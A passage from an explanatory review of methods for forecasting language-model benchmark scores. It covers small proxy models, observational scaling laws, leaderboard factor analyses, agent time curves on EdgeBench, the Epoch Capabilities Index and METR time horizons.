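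Their most impressive saving in compute was in predicting the mean score over ten tasks. Using proxies from models with as few as 4 million parameters, they correctly ordered more than 85% of pairs of DataDecide training texts by that mean, with about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking the texts by the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. Because the proxies were used to predict a mean, the result does not show that such tiny models can pick the best text for a particular task.

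### When the training text stays the same

Much of the difficulty in predicting individual tasks comes from changes in the training data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues argue that if the data stay fixed, models with the same validation loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. They take this rule from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and test it on two architectures that differ in where the network rescales its internal values. On several tasks that small models can partly do, such as ARC-Easy, both architectures followed the same curve relating loss to accuracy.

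If the rule holds, a developer who only wants to improve a model often doesn't need to forecast its scores on individual tasks. Of two designs trained on the same text, the one that reaches each loss with less compute will also gain each ability with less compute, even if nobody knows at what loss a given ability appears. The rule is consistent with the shared loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found across model sizes.

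However, this rule does not make a task's score known in advance, because a small model can show the score at a given loss only if it reaches that loss, and the largest models reach lower losses than any small one. The rule also stops applying when the training text changes, as with C4 and RedPajama on CoQA. It probably has exceptions even when the data is fixed. For example, Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models had similar training losses but split into two groups by MMLU score.

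The new experiments also show that forecasts can be unreliable when too few training settings are tried on the small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate curve only with 256.

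Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A badly tuned small model distorts the loss forecast and every task forecast that relies on it. Even with careful tuning, curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per size agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much.

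### What a forecaster must already have

The methods differ most in the evidence they require, and in whether that evidence exists before the expensive run begins.

| Study | Evidence needed | Share of the target's own run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Small models with the same architecture and training text, some of them above chance on the task | None |
| *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* | Scores on every item from small models of several sizes | None |
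| Lourie and colleagues | A forecast of the loss, and a model trained on the same text that has reached it | None |
| Patel and colleagues | Worked solutions, and early checkpoints with known accuracies | First 6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Records of many other runs, and the target's early accuracies | First 20% |

The first three methods can help a developer decide whether to start a run, and the last two whether to continue one. Forecasting from the first fifth of a run takes a lot of compute. As a share of the target run's compute, it is about six times what the whole ladder used for the 7-billion-parameter target. People outside the company that trains a model can rarely use any of these methods, because they lack the small models, the early checkpoints or the training text.

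All the curve-fitting methods also need scores that have started to improve. Bhagia and colleagues ran into this limit when forecasting the version of MMLU in which the model must answer with the letter of the right option. Their small models only guess on that version, so there was no trend to fit. In the two large target runs, accuracy stayed at chance at first, then rose quickly, then climbed steadily. The quick rise came at about 70,000 steps for the smaller target and 20,000 for the larger, and within each run it came at nearly the same step on every task.

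The researchers fitted their curve only to checkpoints from the steady phase and predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points. They made these predictions about halfway through the smaller target's run and a quarter of the way through the larger one's, after the jump had happened.

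## What public models and leaderboards show

People who can't train a series of small models of increasing size can still study the scores that developers and leaderboards publish. These cover thousands of models, far more than any one team could train. But nobody controls how the models differ. A larger model from another developer usually also differs in training text and architecture, and often in post-training (training after the main run, for example to make the model follow instructions). A difference in score can therefore have several causes besides scale.

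Many leaderboard entries are closely related, because people make new models by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing ones. A model's descendants usually share its size and most of its training text, so if 900 of a leaderboard's 1,000 entries descend from ten base models, the leaderboard provides closer to 110 independent observations about scale than 1,000.

### Predicting missing BIG-bench results

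BIG-bench is a collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, on subjects from arithmetic to social bias. Its organizers, Srivastava and colleagues, rated each task's curve in two ways. *Linearity* is how reliably performance improves with scale, and *breakthroughness* is the extent to which models learn the task only beyond a critical scale. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that whether tasks with high linearity are easier to forecast than tasks with high breakthroughness depends on what the forecaster has already seen.

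"How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities? A Case Study on BIG-bench" uses 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families, on 313 tasks, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. It excludes tasks on which every model scored zero and those with fewer than 100 questions. It trains a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and parameter count, the task, and the number of worked examples.

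In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The typical error is the root mean square error, in points.

| Results to predict | R² | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random results from the whole collection | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| All results of a third of the families on a third of the tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| All results with three worked examples, from those with fewer | 0.93 | 6.2 |
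| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
| All results of the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

The first test is easy because most of the missing results are similar to results in the training data. If the data include a model's scores on a task with one worked example and with three, the network can usually predict the score with two. The second test is harder, but the training data still include the held-out families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the held-out tasks. Only the last two rows test predictions for a model larger than any in the training data from the same family. PaLM is the more extreme case because its largest version has almost twice as many parameters as any other model in the data.

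Even the high R² values come in large part from differences between tasks. A baseline that predicts each score by adding a fixed number for the model to a fixed number for the task reaches 0.71 on the random test, though it reflects only that some tasks are easier and some models stronger. For someone interested in one task, the correlation between predictions and results within that task is a better measure. Ye and colleagues calculated it for every task, and the network's average was 0.82 on the random test and 0.62 on the second one.

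On the random test, one of the five most predictable tasks was a version of modified arithmetic, which has high breakthroughness. Ye and colleagues suggest that the training data included the same jump in another model family, or with a different number of worked examples, so the network could infer it for the missing result. Across all the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, R² was 0.94, close to the 0.95 for the rest. But when the training data included none of a model family's results on a task, the network sometimes predicted breakthroughs that did not happen.

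A few results from a new model make its other scores much easier to predict. When the network could also train on a tenth of the largest PaLM model's results, R² on most of the others rose from 0.15 to 0.68. The choice of tasks also matters. BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, was a misleading guide to the rest of BIG-bench. Predictions from 24 of its tasks suggested that a 2-billion-parameter Google model was better than GPT-3 Large. On the full collection, GPT-3 Large did better on 30% of tasks and the Google model on 14%, and they tied on the rest.

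### Whether one gain predicts the next

A forecaster with results from only one model family can't use a jump in another family's scores as a guide. Within the Gopher and PaLM families, a task's gain from one increase in model size was a poor predictor of its gain from the next. In DeepMind's published results for Gopher, the gain between a small model and the 7-billion-parameter one had almost no correlation across BIG-bench tasks with the gain between 7 billion and 280 billion. The same was true across MMLU subjects. For PaLM, the gain from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 billion to 540 billion.

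Noise alone should make the correlation between successive gains negative. If the middle of three models gets a lucky score, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. When scores differ only by independent noise of equal size, the correlation is −0.5. Scores on single MMLU subjects can be noisy. Many subjects have only about 100 questions, so a model that guesses among four options has a standard error of about 4 points. The Gopher models with up to 7 billion parameters scored close to chance, and among the smallest Gopher models the correlation was in fact negative.

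Real differences between tasks push in the other direction. Suppose that each task improves by its own fixed amount per step, with a variance of v across tasks, and that each score has a noise variance of σ². The correlation between successive gains is then

(v − σ²) / (v + 2σ²)

which is zero only when v equals σ². It would be a strange coincidence if the two cancelled out in several datasets, so noise looks like a poor explanation.

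This reply to the noise objection is weaker than it seems, because it treats the two gains as similar in size. If the small and middle models both guess, with noise of 4 points, and the large model's true gains vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation is only about −0.18. With MMLU's 57 subjects, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.13, so −0.18 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

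Sudden improvements can produce the same pattern without any noise. If every task jumps exactly once, and the jumps are spread evenly over k steps, successive gains have a correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five steps and −0.1 for eleven. A correlation near zero is therefore consistent with either noisy scores or abrupt improvements. It does suggest that a task's last gain is a poor predictor of its next when each model is eight or more times larger than the one before. The training experiments that forecast single tasks well used several model sizes, and some of their small models were already on the rising part of the curve.

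### What tasks have in common

Published scores look more orderly when one compares models across many tasks at once, because much of the variation reflects a single general factor that accounts for most of what the tasks have in common.

An average measures the general factor better than one task does. Rescale the scores on each of n tasks to have a variance of 1 across models, and suppose that any two tasks have a correlation of r. By the earlier formula for correlated noise, the variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/n. The shared part, r, is now the signal, and averaging shrinks only the rest. The *reliability* of the average is the part of this variance that comes from what the tasks share:

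reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is 0.5, the reliability is 0.50 for one task and 0.94 for an average of 17.

Averaging across tasks removes noise, but it also removes the effect of real skills that few other tasks call for, such as reading Persian. With r at 0.5, knowing every model's general factor exactly would account for only half the variation in scores on a single task.

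r also depends on which models one compares. In a collection that runs from tiny to very large models, the variance in general ability might be nine times the task-specific variance, which makes r 0.9. Among models of similar size, the two variances might be equal, and r would fall to 0.5 on the same tasks. A general factor that is strong across a whole leaderboard may therefore still separate the leading models poorly.

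In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for common dimensions in the scores of 77 base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. The models came from 21 families and had 70 million to 180 billion parameters. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. On eight benchmarks, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. They also cite an earlier study by David Ilić, in which one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards.

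Within most families, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But individual benchmarks can behave quite differently. These are the published scores of the smallest and largest Pythia models, which differ about 170-fold in compute:

| Benchmark | 70 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 27% | 70% |
| ARC-Challenge | 21% | 41% |
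| XWinograd (pronouns, in several languages) | 51% | 68% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 66% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0% | 12% |
| MMLU | 25% | 26% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 48% | 33% |
| Average of the seven | 32% | 45% |

The average rises by 13 points while MMLU stays at chance and TruthfulQA falls by 15 points. But in the Llama 2 family, which was trained on far more text, both MMLU and TruthfulQA scores rise between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

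### From simple benchmarks to harder tasks

Ruan and colleagues make the strongest case from public models that single-task scores are predictable. They avoid using compute as the main predictor because it is a poor common scale for models from different developers. For example, BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used almost seven times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model with 4 billion, but scored 31% on MMLU while the smaller model scored 57%. They propose that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into a few basic capabilities, but that the relation between those capabilities and any harder task is the same for all families.

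The method has three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on the simple benchmarks and reduce them to the first three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃.
2. Fit an S-curve from these components to the weaker models' scores on the target task.
3. Calculate the components of a stronger model from its own benchmark scores, and read its expected score off the curve.

The curve usually takes the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

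where the four fitted numbers β₁, β₂, β₃ and α differ from task to task. A task that draws on programming, for instance, can give more weight to the components in which coding scores count for most.

For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models that used no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The tests included four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts tracked the rise in scores on all four, with much smaller errors than curves based on compute or number of parameters.

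On the arithmetic tests, many of the models used for fitting already had nearly perfect scores under the usual cut-off, which made the forecasts trivial. The researchers therefore lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the simple benchmarks. Because they had so many models, they could also see the whole S-curve on these tasks. Earlier plots had only a handful of points, and scores appeared to jump.

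They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is better evidence than an ordinary held-out test, because nobody could adjust the formulas after seeing the new scores. The forecasts for the four tasks were close to the actual scores. A forecast of GSM8K scores under plain prompting was somewhat off, but still more accurate than a forecast based on compute.

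On another task, transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast did not closely match the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the simple benchmarks may not cover the skills involved. Forecasts reliably beat those based on compute only when they used several components rather than the general factor alone, and forecasts with three components were consistently the most robust. The smaller components account for about 17% of the variation in benchmark scores, but a particular task may depend heavily on them.

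Even compute gave reasonable forecasts of the BIG-bench Hard score, which combines more than 20 tasks. Ruan and colleagues think this may be because averaging reduces noise. They say compute predicted single tasks poorly mainly because model families differ in efficiency, but those differences affect an average too. Some of the error on single tasks must therefore come from noise or from models' strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks.

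The results on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions, are also forecasts of average scores. On AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, the researchers fitted their curve to weaker models and accurately predicted the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, they tested the prediction on GPT-4 alone. Two or three successes with overall scores are little evidence of how well the method would predict scores on any one agent task.

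The method's main limitation is that it needs the stronger model's scores on the simple benchmarks, so that model must already exist. It can save the cost of a difficult evaluation, or show how a released model is likely to do on a new test. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires first predicting its components from compute, using smaller models of the same family, and any error in that step carries over to every task. Ruan and colleagues later revised the paper to stress that the forecasts start from benchmark scores rather than compute.

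### The size trend across 4,000 models

Scale looks less useful as a predictor in a much larger collection of models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for public models. The leaderboard used six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), BIG-bench Hard, GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest problems in the MATH collection, MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can check).

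They first estimated how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in parameters, and how much this slope varies between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of post-training. If β is the mean slope and V is the total variance of the slopes around it, the reliability of the trend is

β² / (β² + V)

On the leaderboard's ordinary scores this came to 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was about 94% of their mean. If the slopes were normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative.

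The reliability of 0.53 reflects differences between contributors and architectures as well as between benchmarks, so it doesn't measure the predictability of a single task. Differences between benchmarks made up 30% of the variation in slopes, more than any other source. Contributors added 17% and architectures 13%, and most of the rest came from combinations of these factors. If only the benchmarks differed, the reliability would be about 0.79. Much of the instability therefore comes from mixing recipes, which a developer who trains all the models can avoid.

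Hardy and colleagues then went from benchmark scores to individual questions. In their model, the chance of a right answer depends on a general ability g, which affects every benchmark, and a specific ability s, which affects only the benchmark that contains the question:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·g + c·s − d)))

Here d is the question's difficulty, and a and c are how strongly the question depends on each ability. The researchers estimated how size affects g and each s, allowing for differences between contributors and types of post-training. The table's last column shows the estimated effect of using a chat template, a standard prompt format that usually indicates instruction tuning.

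| Ability | Change per tenfold parameters | Reliability of that change | Effect of a chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Specific to MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 |
| Specific to MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 |
| Specific to BIG-bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Specific to IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 |

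General ability rises very consistently with size, with a reliability of 0.97. Hardy and colleagues warn against comparing this figure too directly with the 0.53. The lower figure counts differences between benchmarks as instability, while the higher one describes a single dimension after the statistical model has assigned those differences to specific abilities and adjusted for other influences. Both figures measure how consistent a slope is, and neither comes from predicting the scores of larger, held-out models. Individual models can lie far from the line even when its slope is well known.

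Scores on a benchmark can rise with model size even when the slope for its specific ability is near zero. On BIG-bench Hard, for example, larger models do better because their general ability is higher, and size adds nothing further. MMLU-Pro is the exception, with a clear extra gain from size that Hardy and colleagues attribute to knowledge. They describe the effect of size on MuSR as small but negative, but the published estimate is positive, at 0.04. With a reliability of 0.07, this estimate is best treated as zero.

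Post-training can matter more than size for a specific ability. A chat template is associated with a large gain on the IFEval factor and a loss on the MuSR factor, though the MuSR estimate is much less reliable. A forecast of IFEval scores from size alone would therefore miss the main influence on them, and averaging the two benchmarks would hide part of the change because the loss would offset some of the gain.

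When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, the order of the best models also differed from the leaderboard's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Small differences between leading models, which people often care about most, depend heavily on contributors' methods and on the particular benchmarks.

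### Ceilings on single benchmarks

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best post-trained models score at each scale. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, on the same six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute fit these scores about as well as more flexible curves did.

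At 10^24 operations, slightly more than the largest Llama 2 model used, the estimated ceilings were:

| Benchmark | Ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| IFEval | 83% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% |
| MATH, hardest problems | 54% |
| MuSR | 54% |
| GPQA | 42% |

These ceilings describe what people had achieved with known methods, so a new method can exceed them. To see how quickly the ceilings go out of date, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On BIG-bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

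Only 2% of models should exceed the ceiling, so an error of 2 points is large. It means that either 4% of models exceeded it or none did. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, about 40% lower than the 3.6 points for a fixed ceiling that ignored compute. The researchers tested only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the result shows stability over time but doesn't test extrapolation to larger models.

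A ceiling is also easier to predict than a particular model's score. Base models trained with more compute fairly often scored lower than those trained with less, while the ceiling for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so the score a developer gets on those two depends greatly on post-training.

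The MATH ceiling kept rising from one period to the next at the same compute, and the IFEval ceiling also moved, but less. Averaging the six ceilings would make either change look much smaller.

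## Frontier models and long-running agents

Leaderboard studies relate a model's score to its size or training compute. An AI agent's score also depends on how long it works, because it can try something, look at the result and try again. *EdgeBench* tracks agents' scores over many hours of work, and the curve for the average score is far smoother than the curves for individual tasks.

### Twelve hours of work

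ByteDance's Seed team assembled 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the team recorded their effort. The agent works in a closed environment where it can run its own tests. It submits its work to a separate program, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The program also scores snapshots of the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results.

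The team tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model attempted every task three times for 12 hours, which gives 402 curves per model. On some tasks the score rose steadily, on others it rose quickly and then levelled off, and on others it stayed flat for hours before a late breakthrough. But the average over all tasks closely followed

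S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the average of the best scores reached after working time t. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the average reaches half the ceiling, and β is the steepness of the curve on a logarithmic time axis. R² was at least 0.997 for every model.

For example, with a ceiling of 54.7, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 1, the formula roughly reproduces the published averages for Claude Opus 4.8. It gives 39.1 points after 2 hours, 48.3 after 6 and 51.3 after 12, compared with measured scores of 39.0, 48.1 and 51.3. It predicts that another 12 hours of work would add only 1.6 points.

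The ByteDance team also tested the formula as a forecast. They fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour run, with a typical error (root mean square) below 1 point for every model. But the averages had flattened by then, so a much simpler method also does well. The last column of the table comes from extending a straight line through the scores at 4 and 6 hours out to 12 hours, with time on a logarithmic axis.

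| Model | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Straight-line forecast for 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 32.2 |

The straight line misses by 0.8 points on average, while a forecast of no change after 6 hours would miss by 2.0 to 4.5. The comparison with the team's forecast is rough, because their error covers the whole period from 6.5 to 12 hours. Still, much of the forecast's accuracy comes from how little the averages changed. Service interruptions may explain the line's worst miss, on GPT-5.4. They were more frequent in the second half of that model's runs, and the team also suggests them as a reason its scores drifted from their own forecast.

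### What a near-perfect fit can hide

The high R² is partly due to how the researchers built the curves. Each curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, so bad attempts late in a run don't affect it. Neighbouring points are not independent, because each includes all the progress made before it. Thousands of points along one smooth curve therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of separate measurements.

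Other S-curves fit almost as well. The team compared typical errors over runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours. The error was 0.390 points for their formula, 0.398 for a curve based on the normal distribution (the log-probit), and 0.402 and 0.404 for two others. A straight line in logarithmic time had an error of 0.717, which is 1.84 times the formula's. The unexplained share of the variation grows with the square of the error, so if a curve has an R² of 0.998, a line with 1.84 times its error would still have an R² of about 0.993 on the same data.

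Best-so-far scores can also rise through luck. During development, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack submitted 311 attempts, with a mean score of 484 and a best score of 1,501. To see how much repeated attempts could explain, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, once as a continuous run and once as six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience did help.

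### From jagged tasks to one curve

To explain the S-curve, the ByteDance team treats a task's score as a collection of small units, such as tests passed or lemmas proved. Each unit that the agent completes makes related units easier to reach. If x is the share completed, progress depends both on what the agent can build on, x, and on what is left to do, 1 − x. The team assumes that influence between the completed and remaining units is well mixed, which gives

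dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the fitted curve, with x as a share of the ceiling. A further assumption is that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required, while the agent searches at a steady rate. The difficulty it can reach then grows with the logarithm of working time, which is why the curve uses that logarithm.

Scores on a task with only a few large components will still improve in jumps. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave. It raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved that score by at least 0.1 points. The speed and separation of the colliding black holes counted for 30% of the total. Between the fourth and fifth hours, GPT-5.5 raised its score on that component from 64.2 to 89.0, which added about 7 points to the total.

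The team's theorem concerns the average of many such tasks. Suppose that task b follows an S-curve with steepness β_b, and that its midpoint lies δ_b away from a common midpoint on the logarithmic time axis. As the number of tasks grows, the average approaches a single S-curve with steepness β, provided that:

- the jumps within tasks average out, and the influence within each task is well mixed;
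- the tasks start close to their own S-curves;
- the mean size of δ_b shrinks to zero;
- the mean size of β_b − β shrinks to zero.

The proof first replaces each jagged task with its own smooth curve, then limits how far those curves can lie from the common one. At a logarithmic distance u from the common midpoint, the difference between the average and the common curve is at most

¼ × (|u|B + β₊D)

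where B is the mean size of β_b − β, D is the mean size of δ_b, and β₊ is the largest steepness the tasks can have. If every task has a steepness of 1 but the midpoints are typically a factor of three away from the common midpoint, D is about 1.1 and the bound is 27% of the ceiling. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1%, the midpoints would have to agree to within about 4% on average. The actual difference may be much smaller than the bound, because early and late tasks partly offset each other.

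Adding tasks averages out their jumps but does not bring their midpoints closer together, so whether the midpoint condition holds depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. The team acknowledges that if the midpoints are widely spread, the fitted midpoint will depend on how long the experiment lasts. It is doubtful that EdgeBench meets the condition, because scores on some of its tasks level off early while scores on others jump late.

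The log-probit curve has a different explanation, which allows the tasks' midpoints to be widely spread. If each task's score jumps once, and the logarithms of the jump times follow a normal distribution, the average score is exactly a log-probit. The log-probit's typical error was only 0.008 points larger than the team's formula's, far too small a difference to decide between them. The team therefore bases its choice on the mechanism, citing the advantage of continuous runs over restarts. That result supports the idea that agents build on earlier work, but even when they do, their scores on different tasks can start rising quickly at very different times.

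The improvement in fit from one task to all 134 does not settle the matter either, because it would occur under both explanations.

### Longer work and newer models

The formula describes the effect of working time, not training compute. It could help a developer decide whether to let an agent continue for another six hours, but it requires data from the first part of that agent's run. It can't predict the ceiling or midpoint for a model that nobody has trained.

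A model's average score is also a poor guide to which tasks it does well. GPT-5.4 averaged slightly more than GLM-5.1, 39.3 points to 37.4. It led by much more on formal mathematics, 40.8 to 24.6, but trailed on professional work, 38.8 to 43.5.

To compare generations of models, the ByteDance team measured how much models raised their scores in two hours on 18 of the tasks. They chose tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same. The improvement grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the fitted trend doubles about every three months. The team did not test the trend on a model released after those used to fit it. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because task scores can't exceed 100.

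### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that compares models over several years has to combine different benchmarks, because older tests become too easy and newer ones are too hard for older models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It links them through models that took more than one. The index is not a mean of percentages. Instead, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses an S-curve for each benchmark:

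expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its value on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or compute. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch puts them on a common scale.

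The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

A steady rise in the index can produce a rapid rise in the score on one benchmark. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI notes that a steep curve suggests models will soon reach the top of the benchmark.

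Epoch assumes that a model's actual score on a benchmark varies around its expected score with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score as a fraction and σ depends on the benchmark. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 10%. Even a forecaster who knew a model's index value exactly would often mispredict its score on a single benchmark by that much.

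The index is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a value of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch fixes GPT-5's value, so it has no interval.

The record score on the index, like an agent's best-so-far score, can never fall, but it can stay flat for a time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held the top position longer than any other model. The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI found that it rose by 90% in April 2024. If the later rate was about 16 points a year, the earlier one was about 8. A forecaster who extended the old trend for two years would have predicted a score about 15 points too low, which is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

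*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, proposes using the index for simple forecasts and for detecting such accelerations. Those uses require a consistent scale. The forum essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, because equal intervals follow from the statistical model and do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Epoch can also change its method or set of benchmarks, and the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has special rules for such changes. Even for this broad index, traders at one point gave no five-point range more than a 28% chance.

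### Time horizons pool tasks as well

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarizes a model's results as a *time horizon*. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/T₅₀)^b)

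where T is the time a person needs, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b is how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The horizon pools tasks of many kinds. A two-hour horizon could come from a model that completes nearly every two-hour task in one field and almost none in another.

For 80% success, the formula gives a horizon of T₅₀/4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and about a tenth if b is 0.6. In late 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

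These horizons have since become much longer. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. Epoch AI notes that METR's trend accelerated by 40% in October 2024, about six months after the larger acceleration in Epoch's own index. Estimates of when progress sped up, and by how much, can therefore depend on which pooled measure is used.

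### A benchmark that outran the index

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its publisher, ARC Prize, reports that humans can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% under comparable conditions.

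A forecaster relying on the steady rise of the Epoch index would have expected a much smaller gain. The index uses S-curves, so log-odds, the logarithm of a score divided by its distance from 100%, are a natural scale for comparing the two. The gain from 0.5% to 62.7% is 5.8 units on this scale. At 16 points a year, the index rises by about 8 points in six months. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 units per point, that would add about 1.7 units and raise the score from 0.5% to just under 3%. The actual gain would require a slope of about 0.7.

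ARC-AGI-3 may also fit poorly on a single scale of difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, and proposes four separate skills instead of one general capability. A model could then improve greatly on the skill a test needs while its overall capability changes much less.

However, part of the gain had come by July, when ARC Prize recorded 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. From March to July, the log-odds of the score rose by about 1.1 a month. Extending that rate for another six weeks gives about 66%, close to GPT-6 Astra's score. This calculation uses only two points and was made after the fact, so it does not prove that the score was predictable. But it fits the training experiments, where forecasts improved once a task's score had begun to rise.

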